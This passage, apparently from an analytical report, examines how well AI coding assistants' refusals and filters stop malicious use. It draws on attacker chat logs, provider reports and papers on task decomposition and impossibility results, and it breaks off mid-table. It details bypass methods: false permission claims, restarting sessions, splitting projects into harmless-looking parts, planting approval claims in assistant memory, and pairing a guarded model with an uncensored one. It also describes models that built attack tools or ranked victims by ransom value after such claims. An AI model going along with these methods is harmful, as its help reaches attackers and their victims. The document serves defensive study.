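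The case studies are also biased in the other direction. Someone who gave up after a single refusal leaves too little material for one, so Guru and colleagues would have had no reason to select the account. Leaving these people out makes the safeguards look weaker, because the safeguards worked on them. Nobody outside the companies can say which group is larger, and the companies can count only the people who gave up.

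The choice of cases adds another distortion. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel operations for its September report, and that they are not typical misuse. These cases show that splitting a task can work, but not how common it is.

This bias probably affects the claim about novel capabilities most. An attacker who can do something new with a model is also likely to be better at avoiding detection, or able to run a model privately. Finding nothing new among the banned accounts is therefore weak evidence about what such attackers can do.

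Each company sees only its own part of an attacker's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models at different stages. The Chinese-speaking users in OpenAI's October report, who were developing malware and phishing emails, asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

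Companies can sometimes connect an actor's activity on different models afterwards. OpenAI learned from one of Anthropic's public reports that the actor behind an influence operation on Claude was one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It could make that connection only because both companies had caught the actor. If one model refuses a malware developer and another company's model then helps without raising a flag, the first company records a successful refusal, while the developer looks like an ordinary programmer in the second company's records.

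## What do logs from attackers' own machines show?

When attackers leave their assistants' logs on an exposed server, researchers can read sessions that no provider flagged and see what the attackers did after a refusal, which providers describe only briefly. In the logs described in 2026, the models refused some requests, but the attackers usually got past the refusals by claiming to have permission or by starting again.

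### What Cisco Talos collected

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), the broadest study, draws on prompt logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

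Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection across models and platforms. Most of the attackers persuaded the models to comply, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't disclose how many logs, people or sessions it contains, or how many requests the models refused. "Most" could therefore mean seven out of ten people, or several hundred people. Talos also chose its case studies to show the range of misuse it found, so they don't show how common each kind is.

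Some of the people in the collection may not have been criminals. One user kept a careful workspace for a real bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The workspace listed the permitted targets, and the model helped the user catalogue more than 40 findings. Talos thinks this user was probably legitimate. In other cases it couldn't tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented the client to persuade the model, so a model that helped these users did not necessarily fail.

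Talos describes four main ways around the safeguards. Many attackers made unverified claims of permission, such as saying that they owned the target or were taking part in a security competition. Some split risky work across sessions and files. Others put claims of permission in standing instructions, which the assistant rereads in later sessions. The makers of one toolkit phrased requests neutrally so that individual requests did not look like parts of an attack.

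Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* gave the most prominence to task splitting, but Talos writes that simply claiming to have permission was enough to bypass the controls most of the time. A safeguard that pieces together a split project would do little to stop someone who makes one open request and lies about who owns the target.

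Hephaestus, the toolkit with the neutral phrasing, is also the clearest example of splitting in the collection. It ran whole break-ins without human involvement by dividing the work among more than a dozen narrowly focused AI agents, none of which was given the overall goal. According to Cisco Talos, its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that a model had objected.

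Talos attributes the absence of refusals to the narrow tasks, which rarely trigger a refusal on their own. That is plausible, but Talos doesn't name the models that Hephaestus used. It also notes that some attackers run uncensored models, which lack the usual refusals, on their own machines. If Hephaestus used one of those, the absence of refusals would not be evidence that splitting the work into narrow tasks was effective.

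The neutral phrasing suggests that the operators had some idea of what causes a refusal before they designed the toolkit. They may have learned this from probing, from ordinary use or from other people. Talos reports no record of how.

### A refusal that came after the tool

One user in the Talos collection wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The user said it was for testing the protection on a home network. After some discussion of the target, the model built the basic tool.

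The user then began to report problems that didn't fit the story. The tool was meant to direct a large number of other devices, which turned out to be Android televisions, and the user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. By the time this became clear and the model started to object, the user had the basic tool. The model kept objecting even though the user insisted that the devices were the user's own virtual machines (simulated computers).

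When the model agreed to help, it had little evidence of the user's purpose except the cover story. Its later refusals were better founded because the session by then contained much more evidence of the real purpose. When a safeguard relies on evidence that builds up during a session, the user may receive the most useful help before there is enough evidence to refuse. Simply counting the model's refusals in this case would make the safeguard look more effective than it was.

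The late refusals probably still did some good. Cisco Talos judged that the user had little understanding of programming and relied on the model for repairs, so the user now had to persuade the model again for every repair. Talos thinks the user could have started making money from attacks, but only by getting the model to cooperate. An experienced programmer might have finished the tool alone, in which case the same refusals would have achieved much less.

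The user asked for an attack tool from the start and gave a false explanation of its purpose, so they don't appear to have planned to get the harmless parts first. An assistant can therefore refuse late even when the user hasn't deliberately split up the task, because the purpose of a software project becomes clear gradually.

### An objection that one claim reversed

Another case involves bulk email rather than malware, but it is an unusually detailed record of a model changing its assessment. Over five sessions, a user had an AI model build and run a system that sent real messages to old email addresses to find out which still worked. The system was designed for tens of millions of records, some of which seemed to come from other companies' customers.

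When the user asked whether the project was legal, the model distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to people who had never signed up. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the messages implied that the recipients had an account with the sender. The user disputed the legal argument, and the model conceded some points but still called the messages deceptive.

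The user then claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's own service. The model accepted this without evidence and concluded that the messages were accurate and the ethical problem was gone. The names of the data files pointed to other companies, but the model offered an innocent explanation that the user had not suggested. The user had elsewhere described the files as distinct outside audiences.

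If the claim had been true, it would have answered much of the objection about deception. The model was wrong to accept it despite contrary evidence in the same project. Talos also found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the service had collected people's address books and sent invitations in their names. A model can't be expected to know the history of every small company, but it could have asked why the user's former members were listed in files named after other businesses.

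Talos doesn't report that the model stopped work while it objected. The user had asked for an opinion about legality, so the reversal may have changed only the opinion. Such an objection can easily look like a refusal in a log, even if the user still gets everything they asked for.

### Where the models held firm

Talos's general conclusion is harsher than some of its cases suggest. When users appeared to be novices or dishonest people trying to earn bug bounties, the models often required proof of authorization. One refused to test a company's systems without a link to a bounty programme or a written agreement. In another exchange, the model would check whether a flaw existed by reading data, but it refused to change or delete anything on a live system, with or without a bounty programme. At other times, users overcame an objection just by repeating that the work was for a bounty.

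Talos also found that the model behaved inconsistently across 64 sessions with a Portuguese-speaking user who may have been doing some legitimate consulting. The model refused to run a dangerous exploit against a live website without written authorization, and it recognized and declined a request for a fake human-resources form designed to steal passwords. But in other conversations, it carried out password-guessing attacks after the user briefly claimed ownership. Some of these attacks were against a shared server that the user had acknowledged did not belong to the target.

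The requests differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. An exploit that can corrupt a server's memory may deserve more caution than an attempt to guess a password. To measure the inconsistency, someone would have to send the same request in many fresh sessions and count the refusals.

Attackers can benefit from inconsistent refusals without understanding why they vary. Axios reports that some attackers opened a new session partway through a task to get around restrictions. The new session doesn't include the earlier refusal or what the user said to prompt it, so the model has to infer the task's purpose again from the project files.

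Even consistent refusals only work while the attacker keeps using the same model. A Spanish-speaking user in Cisco Talos's collection wanted to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. The model refused, and after spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the user's AI agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

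The refusal delayed the user, which has some value, but it did not prevent the attack. The companies' reports had raised the possibility that a refused attacker would switch models, and this attacker's own records show that happening. Talos names neither model, so it isn't clear how much capability the user lost by switching.

### Ten policy violations in a thousand sessions

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS, describes an attacker who broke into a server and installed Claude Code and Codex on it to attack other targets. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning up the server, then shared the copy with OALABS. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions and files documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced nine policy violations and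 GPT-5.2-Codex one, a count the Talos study does not provide.

This is about one violation per hundred sessions, but a refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system declines, and one session can include many requests. In an earlier investigation, Gambit Security, a startup in Tel Aviv, recovered logs from a break-in at Mexican government agencies. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the 34 sessions contained 1,088 prompts, which led the assistant to run 5,317 commands. If the OALABS sessions were at all similar, violations followed far less than one percent of requests.

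On the other hand, some of the sessions probably contained nothing harmful. The attacker had stolen the copy of Claude Code from a software developer, and its folders still held the developer's sessions on website design and other ordinary projects. OALABS gives "more than 1,000" as both the number of sessions it collected and the number of attacker sessions, so readers can't tell whether it excluded the developer's. The attacker also used Claude for innocent tasks, such as editing a résumé. Removing all the harmless sessions would raise the rate of violations.

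The number of refusals is also uncertain. OALABS counted recorded policy violations, but a model can decline a request in ordinary words, or do only the safe part of it, without the log necessarily recording a violation. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker usually overcame the assistants' reluctance by claiming the work was authorized or was research. The models may therefore have refused more than ten times, although the article may be describing the same ten violations.

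A refusal rate wouldn't show what the attacker eventually obtained, either. If the model declines a request once and answers it on the second attempt, the refusal rate is 50%, but the attacker has the answer. After a violation, this attacker typically made the request sound less aggressive and put more emphasis on having permission. Help Net Security reports that this worked in most cases. The ten violations do support the narrower conclusion that recorded blocks hardly interrupted this attacker's work.

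After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating how much money the stolen data could bring in. Help Net Security quotes OALABS as finding that both assistants raised most of their violations during this phase, often because they correctly identified selling stolen data as outside an authorized test. The safeguards responded when a request contradicted the cover story, but by then the attacker already had the data, much as the denial-of-service user already had the tool. The attacker also eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion.

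OALABS also ran into several policy violations when it used Claude to build a program for analysing the logs. It doesn't say which version of Claude blocked the work, so its experience can't be compared directly with the attacker's. Still, Claude blocked requests from both the investigators and the attacker, which suggests that the blocks depended heavily on how a request looked.

### The Aur0ra chats

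A smaller set of logs comes from Aur0ra, a ransomware group that left a server exposed. Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions there between the group and Cursor's assistant, dated 8 April to 21 May 2026. Gambit reports that the hackers got the assistant to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming that the break-ins were a simulation, according to *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*, a Reuters article in Business Standard. Reuters independently reviewed parts of the chats and identified six of the victims.

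The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused a handful of times. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the hackers almost always got around the refusals by restarting the conversation and stressing that it was all a test. One log contains written reasoning from the model that the work was legal because it took place in a test environment.

This reasoning is better evidence about the effect of the false claim than the success of the second attempt alone. A model may answer the same request differently in different sessions, so a successful retry could be luck. The reasoning indicates that the claim influenced the decision, although models don't always describe the causes of their answers accurately.

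Sela estimated that the assistant "probably" made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster by saving them manual work. This is an expert's guess rather than a measurement. Reuters could not determine how much the assistant contributed to the break-ins.

### Why these findings and the companies' claims can both be true

OpenAI and Anthropic report that their models refused direct requests for malware. The logs don't disprove this, because the attackers seldom made openly criminal requests. OALABS found that the attacker it studied presented every request as part of an authorized test. The models were more likely to object when a request was hard to reconcile with legitimate work, as with the password-stealing form. So a model may refuse most openly malicious requests and still help with many equally harmful ones when the user lies about having permission.

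But an attacker's lie about their purpose does not excuse every answer. OALABS describes a session in which Claude ranked the attacker's victims by how much ransom their data might bring, because the attacker had called the question security research. A legitimate tester would rarely need such a ranking, so Claude had good reason to doubt the claim without verifying anyone's identity.

Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were in a difficult position because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities or test defences for a living. That explains why models take claims of permission into account, but not why a model would accept a claim that contradicted its own evidence, as happened with the bulk mailer.

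The logs may also make the safeguards look weaker than they are because, like the companies' case studies, they tend to leave out people who gave up after a refusal. OALABS acknowledges that the attacker it studied used older models, which may have been more likely to help. The OALABS and Aur0ra logs also cannot show how well Anthropic's newer real-time blocking would have worked against the same people.

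These logs contain little evidence of attackers testing safeguards for its own sake. After a refusal, they mostly worked around it by rewording the request, restarting or changing models, and then continued with the project. A few attackers saved what had worked. A Russian-speaking fraudster in the Talos collection stored a general claim of approval in the assistant's memory, so that it applied to every later session. In a separate investigation, the security company CloudSEK found an operator who reused a standard Chinese-language claim of authorized testing. These attackers had presumably learned that such claims help, but they could as easily have learned it from a forum as from their own trials.

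### How much skill mattered

Many of the attackers achieved less than their assistants' compliance would suggest. Cisco Talos attributes this mainly to differences in skill. It found that novices could produce tools that technically worked but couldn't improve them. Experienced attackers used the same models to build effective platforms for breaking into systems or to find previously unknown flaws.

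The bulk mailer is an example of the first group. Talos considered this person a capable email operator but a weak programmer, and the system had faults that the user could notice but not repair. The signature that lets email providers verify a sender failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited the messages. Much of the model's work was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The model's mistakes and the user's inability to correct them held the operation back more than any refusal did.

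Other attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with refusal or the user's skill, though a more skilled user might have chosen better methods. The Portuguese-speaking user's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked, and even an expert can't guess a strong password. A Chinese-speaking user, who said the work was for a competition, had an assistant perform more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. The assistant found a way to view recordings from live cameras, but it failed to take over a server because it couldn't get the exploit to work.

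The OALABS case fits Talos's conclusion less well. The attacker gave vague instructions and left Claude to research the targets, write the exploits and collect the data, yet broke into at least 14 companies. Low skill evidently didn't prevent the break-ins, but it may have limited the attacker's profit. Help Net Security reports that the logs contain no confirmation that the attacker made any money, though the attacker could have sold the data somewhere the logs don't cover.

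An affiliate of the Aurora ransomware group (also spelled Aur0ra) is at the other extreme. CloudSEK (2026) examined the affiliate's exposed home directory. The affiliate broke into more than 20 organizations between April and July, and CloudSEK traced a ransom payment from one of them. The affiliate had custom tools and a well-practised method, and used Cursor to plan attacks in the final weeks covered by the records. Cursor was probably useful, but the affiliate would have been dangerous without it. Some of this activity may overlap with the activity in Gambit's logs.

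A person's judgment still matters when the assistant does most of the technical work. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server where an operator used Claude Code to support an operation with more than 900 confirmed successful exploits. The software attacked targets indiscriminately, and the operator then sorted the results and checked the stolen data to decide what was worth pursuing.

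The effect of skill is hard to separate from that of the assistant because researchers often infer both from the same files. Talos had no conversations from a French-speaking attacker who built a system for stealing passwords and other credentials, so it judged the attacker's programming ability from the instruction files, the tools and their output. If poor results are part of the evidence for low skill, the two will tend to go together even if skill has little effect on results. The evidence of low skill is better for users such as the Portuguese speaker, who repeatedly asked how to run the code that the model had written.

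Finding an AI assistant on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that it wrote the malware. One Turkish-speaking operator used AI throughout a server environment that also supported cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers. But the conversations that Talos recovered contain no evidence that the AI was used to create or run the mining tools.

These difficulties affect the disagreement between Cisco Talos and OpenAI about what attackers gained. OpenAI compared its model's answers with public sources and found no sign of new capabilities. Talos compared the results with what each person seemed able to do alone, and concluded, for example, that AI had significantly expanded the bulk mailer's reach. Both can be right about the people they studied. Talos's comparison comes closer to measuring uplift, but Talos never saw the same people work without an assistant, so it can't say how large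 the uplift was.

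## Why can filters miss a harmful project whose parts look harmless?

A filter that checks one request at a time can classify every part of a harmful project correctly and still let the whole project through. An attacker who splits up a project therefore doesn't need to lie to the filter, for example by claiming to have permission.

### What the filter calculates

Suppose a malicious project needs n parts, and the developer requests each part separately. The filter estimates the probability that each request belongs to a malicious project, and blocks the request if that probability exceeds a threshold, t.

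The estimate depends on how common malicious projects are, and on how much likelier the request is to come from a malicious project than from a legitimate one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds of malice after the request = odds before it × P(request | malicious) ÷ P(request | legitimate)

A request for a ransom note would have a very high ratio, but a request for a part with mostly legitimate uses has a low one, so the probability given that request alone stays below t. This can be true of all n parts. The probability given all n requests can still be far above t, but a filter that handles one request at a time never calculates it.

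Even a more accurate filter of the same kind would classify each request as almost certainly legitimate, which is correct based on that request alone. Better classification of the current request cannot remove the ambiguity, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

Existing filters rate most such parts as harmless. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a model split 253 tasks into 1,522 subtasks, about six per task. Three guard models, which are classifiers for unsafe text, each labelled about 97 percent of the subtasks benign. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with 95 to 99 percent of the guards' labels, so the guards don't seem to have overlooked anything obvious. If a guard's labels were independent, about one task in six would have at least one flagged subtask, but a single flag would not show the purpose of the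 other five.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the models that answer the requests. Every model tested gave more help with benign-looking subtasks than with openly malicious requests. When scored on how actionable they were, Claude Sonnet 4's answers got 1.25 on the malicious requests and 2.03 on the subtasks. But the subtasks differed from the malicious requests in apparent purpose as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from splitting up the task.

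### Why the threshold can't simply be lower

Malicious requests are probably rare, so a filter strict enough to catch them would mostly block legitimate users. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests for one part of a project are malicious, and a filter catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9 percent of its alarms are correct. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct.

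This percentage is the filter's precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula:

precision = R × r ÷ (R × r + F × (1 − r))

Here R is the share of malicious cases that the filter catches, F is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags, and r is the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious. The base rate depends on who uses the product, so a filter can look good in a test with many attacks and do badly on real traffic.

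*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates this effect for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model will read). One detector's precision falls from 89 percent when 1 in 10 inputs is an attack, to 43 percent at 1 in 100, and to 7 percent at 1 in 1,000.

A filter's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, also depends on how difficult the harmless cases are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that flag AI agents an attacker has taken over. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases, one detector had a precision of 11.7 percent if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9 percent if they were all difficult. A coding assistant that many security professionals use would probably receive many difficult harmless requests.

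*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates because the true rate is rarely known. The rate of 1 in 10,000 used here could be many times too high or too low.

### What six parts reveal together

The parts together can be much stronger evidence of malice than any one part alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 projects is malicious and that each of six parts is five times as likely to appear in a malicious project as in a legitimate one. If the parts are independent within each kind of project, each part present multiplies the odds that the project is malicious by five.

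| Parts seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the project is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 125 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 625 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 24% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 61% |

Blocking everyone who asked for one part would stop about 2,000 legitimate projects for each malicious one. Most projects that contain all six parts are malicious, but most of the increase in the malicious share comes at the end. A monitor that acts when a project is at least 50 percent likely to be malicious would act only on the sixth request, when the developer already had five parts and might be able to write the last one alone. About 39 percent of the projects it stopped would still be legitimate.

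Programs tend to need certain parts together, so real parts are not independent. Someone who asks for one part of a backup program will probably ask for the others. If legitimate projects often contain the same combination, each additional part is weaker evidence than the table suggests. For example, if the first part multiplies the odds by five but each later part only doubles them, seeing all six raises the probability to about 1.6 percent. If the six parts always appear together in both kinds of project, the last five add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.05 percent.

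Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. Two functions may each be common in legitimate software but almost never appear in the same legitimate program, so seeing both would be more suspicious than a calculation that assumes independence implies. The 61 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. To get a realistic figure, a provider would have to measure how often legitimate projects contain the whole combination. Attackers can change the figure by doing some of the work elsewhere or by making the project resemble a legitimate one.

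### What the impossibility arguments prove

Several papers argue that no filter can fully prevent misuse, but their arguments rely on different assumptions, and some don't involve splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking parts.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or no programs have that property. So no filter can correctly classify the behaviour of every possible program as harmful or harmless.

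The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't show that a filter must fail on the programs people actually request, or that it can't block code it is unable to analyse. More importantly for split projects, a filter may identify exactly what each part does without detecting what the developer wants it for.

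The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a filter that checks only the model's answer can be consistent only if it blocks everything or allows everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to reverse it. It also counts a disguised forbidden answer as forbidden, so any answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. The proof doesn't cover filters that also read the request or use the model's internal states. It also requires certainty, whereas a practical filter can act on probabilities.

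In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, a user requests permitted pieces in separate conversations and combines them using a structure that never passes through the filter. They argue that checking each piece can't guarantee that the combination is permitted. This is a sound objection to any claim that such a filter guarantees safety, but it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed. The attack also requires the user to know the structure and which pieces to request. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

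A newer proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), shows that for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides harmful instructions in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but the filter doesn't. It relies on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail on the models now in use. It also doesn't involve splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking parts.

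Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, ask how much an answer helps the attacker, instead of whether the answer itself is forbidden. They compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) ÷ p(before))

Because the formula includes the final confidence, a rise from 10 to 90 percent counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, although both are ninefold. This makes it possible to add up the help from many individually harmless answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, the paper's bound on the leakage from k answers is kε plus a term for what the answers reveal in combination. To keep total leakage under a fixed limit, a provider must therefore allow less leakage per answer as the number of questions grows.

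This guarantee also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that gives the real answer with a certain probability and otherwise returns nothing useful. If that probability is 30 percent, legitimate users also get only 30 percent of the value. More generally, they prove a limit on how useful a protected model can be. The limit is tightest when legitimate users want the same information as attackers, as they often do with dual-use code.

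To apply the guarantee, a provider would have to specify the forbidden questions and what attackers might already know. The bound for many answers covers only defences that ignore earlier conversations, so it doesn't show what a provider could achieve by linking them. It also doesn't show how much usefulness a coding assistant would lose. In the experiments, which used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, splitting leaked more than an automated jailbreak in all four comparisons, although one of the chemistry differences could easily have been due to chance. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than producing a working program.

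Sun and colleagues derive an exact trade-off for an attacker who uses accounts that the provider can't connect and combines the answers elsewhere. The provider's records would look the same if several strangers had each wanted one part. To stop the project, the provider only has to block one necessary part, and the cheapest choice is the one with the fewest legitimate requests. But it can't tell which request is the attacker's, so it has to block the legitimate ones too. Let D be the number of legitimate requests that the provider must block to protect against every harmful task on its list, and B the average number that it is willing to block. The attacker's lowest achievable success rate is then:

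1 − B ÷ D, or zero if B is larger than D

A provider willing to accept half the false blocks can therefore stop the attacker half the time. The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt per part and that legitimate users' accounts look as new as the attacker's. If legitimate users have established accounts, the provider can be stricter with new ones and stop the attacker much more often. If the attacker can keep retrying, the provider succeeds less often, and with a low limit on false blocks the attacker's chance of success approaches 100%.

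Sun and colleagues also assume that no legitimate user collects all the parts of a harmful task. This favours the defender, because it means that anyone who collects them all is an attacker. But a legitimate software project may need every part. In that case, even a provider that could connect all of a person's accounts would face the same uncertainty as in the six-part example.

### Combining a strong model with one that doesn't refuse

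Some parts of a malicious project have no legitimate use, so splitting the project won't make them look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker who gets these parts from a second model. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless work to a strong model with good safeguards, and the easy but harmful work to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The strong model can behave as its maker intended and still contribute to the harm.

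In the formal version by Jones and colleagues, the attacker has a set of models and chooses a model and a prompt at each turn, based on all the earlier answers. The attacker wins by producing an output that meets a fixed condition, such as being a working malicious program, within a set number of turns. The argument assumes an attacker with limited ability, since someone who could write the program unaided would gain nothing from combining models. The researchers impose this limit mainly by automating the attack, so that a person has to choose the strategy in advance.

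In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, wrote the program without the flaw, and Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, added it. Together they succeeded on 43 percent of 300 tasks. Alone, neither succeeded on more than about 3 percent, even when it did both steps itself, so combining the models mattered more than splitting the task.

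This was the largest gain among the pairs tested. Mistral 7B completed 24 percent of the tasks alone and 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus, so an attacker with this weak model needed the strong one less. Uplift therefore depends partly on which unguarded models are available, and it can shrink as those models improve, even if the strong model's safeguards stay the same.

The results show that combining models can enable misuse, but not that it always does. One model wrote the tasks and another, GPT-4, judged the results, so the success rates are less reliable than an expert's tests would be. Jones and colleagues also didn't try every way of jailbreaking the strong models, and a good jailbreak might have worked better than combining models. The experiments don't measure what a human attacker would gain, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

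### Does splitting leave the attacker with the hard part?

A good objection to much of this argument is that someone has to do the splitting. The developer must know which parts the project needs, ask for versions that fit together and notice when one of them is wrong. As the parts get smaller and more ordinary, the developer does more of this work and the model contributes less. Glukhov and colleagues concede that, in the extreme case, a model that supplies only single letters doesn't help anyone write a forbidden text, because the user would have to know the text already. Smaller parts should therefore help the developer less, and a filter that lets them through may add little to what the developer could already do.

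Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with questions instead of programs. They measured uplift against what a weak, unguarded model could do alone. When the strong model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting the question made the final answer less accurate, which supports the objection.

When the strong model refused, however, the gain from splitting was much larger than this loss. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.3 percent of 50 difficult biology questions when asked directly, and on 45 to 51 percent when a weak model split the questions and combined the answers. On its own, the weak model could do little better than guess. In a test with GPT-4.1, accuracy also rose with the number of parts, which shows that more parts needn't mean less help. This doesn't quite contradict the objection, because the additional questions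 may have covered more of the subject instead of dividing the same content more finely.

These were multiple-choice questions, so some correct answers could have been guesses, and the answers didn't have to combine into a working program. A software project probably depends more on a good plan.

The objection is weaker if a model can also supply the plan, as an assistant did for VoidLink's developer. Jones and colleagues tested a limited version of this with 130 hacking tasks. A weak model proposed related harmless tasks, a strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. This required no human knowledge of how to divide each task, but even the best pair of models succeeded on only 22 percent of the tasks, compared with 11 percent for the weak model alone.

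Better planning can improve these results without teaching the planner anything about the forbidden subject. Brown and colleagues trained a weak model on only harmless examples to split questions, and also had it produce more parts. The success rate rose from 52 to 69 percent against OpenAI's o3 but did not improve against o3-mini. A provider therefore can't assume that only people who understand a harmful project can divide it.

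An attacker who asks a strong model for a plan will probably get a better one than a weak model would produce, but the strong model's provider may see from the request how the parts fit together. Running a weak model on the attacker's own machine keeps the plan private, though the model is more likely to make mistakes. Better open-weight models would make it easier to get a good plan privately.

An attacker who also leaves the assembly to a coding assistant needs even less knowledge. But this puts the parts in one place, where a monitor that combines evidence would have a better chance of recognizing them.

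Splitting a project is probably little trouble for experienced developers, like the more skilled attackers in the recovered logs, because they already know how to divide it. Novices have more trouble planning the split, particularly when the model they use for planning makes mistakes they can't recognize.

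## How is refusal of malicious coding requests measured?

Researchers usually measure refusal by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. The result depends heavily on which requests they send, what they count as a refusal and how they grade the answers. For example, *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that the open-weight model Llama-2-13B refused 89 percent of openly malicious requests, but 10 percent of requests to translate existing malicious code into another programming language.

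### Three rates

Most studies report one or more of these ratios:

refusal rate = harmful requests declined ÷ harmful requests sent

attack success rate = harmful attempts that yield the harmful output ÷ harmful attempts made

false refusal rate = legitimate requests declined ÷ legitimate requests sent

The refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100 percent, because a model can also misunderstand a request or produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues therefore included a category for unclear answers. When they described malicious programs in words and asked for the code, the small model Vicuna-7B refused about 6 percent of the requests and gave harmful answers to 85 percent. Subtracting 85 from 100 would put its refusal rate at 15 percent, more than twice the true figure.

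The false refusal rate is the share of benign requests that a model refuses, so a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) addressed this with a set of benign requests that might look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of them, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70 percent.

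The measured rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which legitimate requests are tested. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding assistants on tasks in restricted computer environments. In the control trials, where the restrictions did not rule out any of the tasks, safeguards caused 18 of 1,335 trials (1.3 percent) to fail. That figure covers only the five setups in which safeguards interfered at all. Safeguards would probably block borderline security requests much more often, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a penetration tester would be refused.

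Researchers testing a coding assistant also have to decide whether to count requests or whole sessions. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find security flaws in applications. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 hit a safety block in 42 of 99 runs (42.4 percent). But a block didn't always end the run, and 7 of the 42 runs still demonstrated a flaw. The share of runs with at least one refusal was therefore higher than the share of tasks that refusals prevented.

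### From a polite refusal to a working program

An assistant that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce working malware. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) graded each output at four levels to show how much this matters. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, used OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant that can run on different models. The assistant started with an empty folder, one unfinished malicious file, or an unfinished malicious project with several files.

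Suppose the researchers send S requests. The assistant complies with C of them, H of those answers are harmful, P of the harmful programs are free of syntax errors, and R of those run to the end without an error. Every rate has the same denominator, so it can only stay level or fall as the grading gets stricter:

C ÷ S ≥ H ÷ S ≥ P ÷ S ≥ R ÷ S

| What counts as success for the attacker | Empty folder | One unfinished file | Unfinished project |
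|---|---|---|---|
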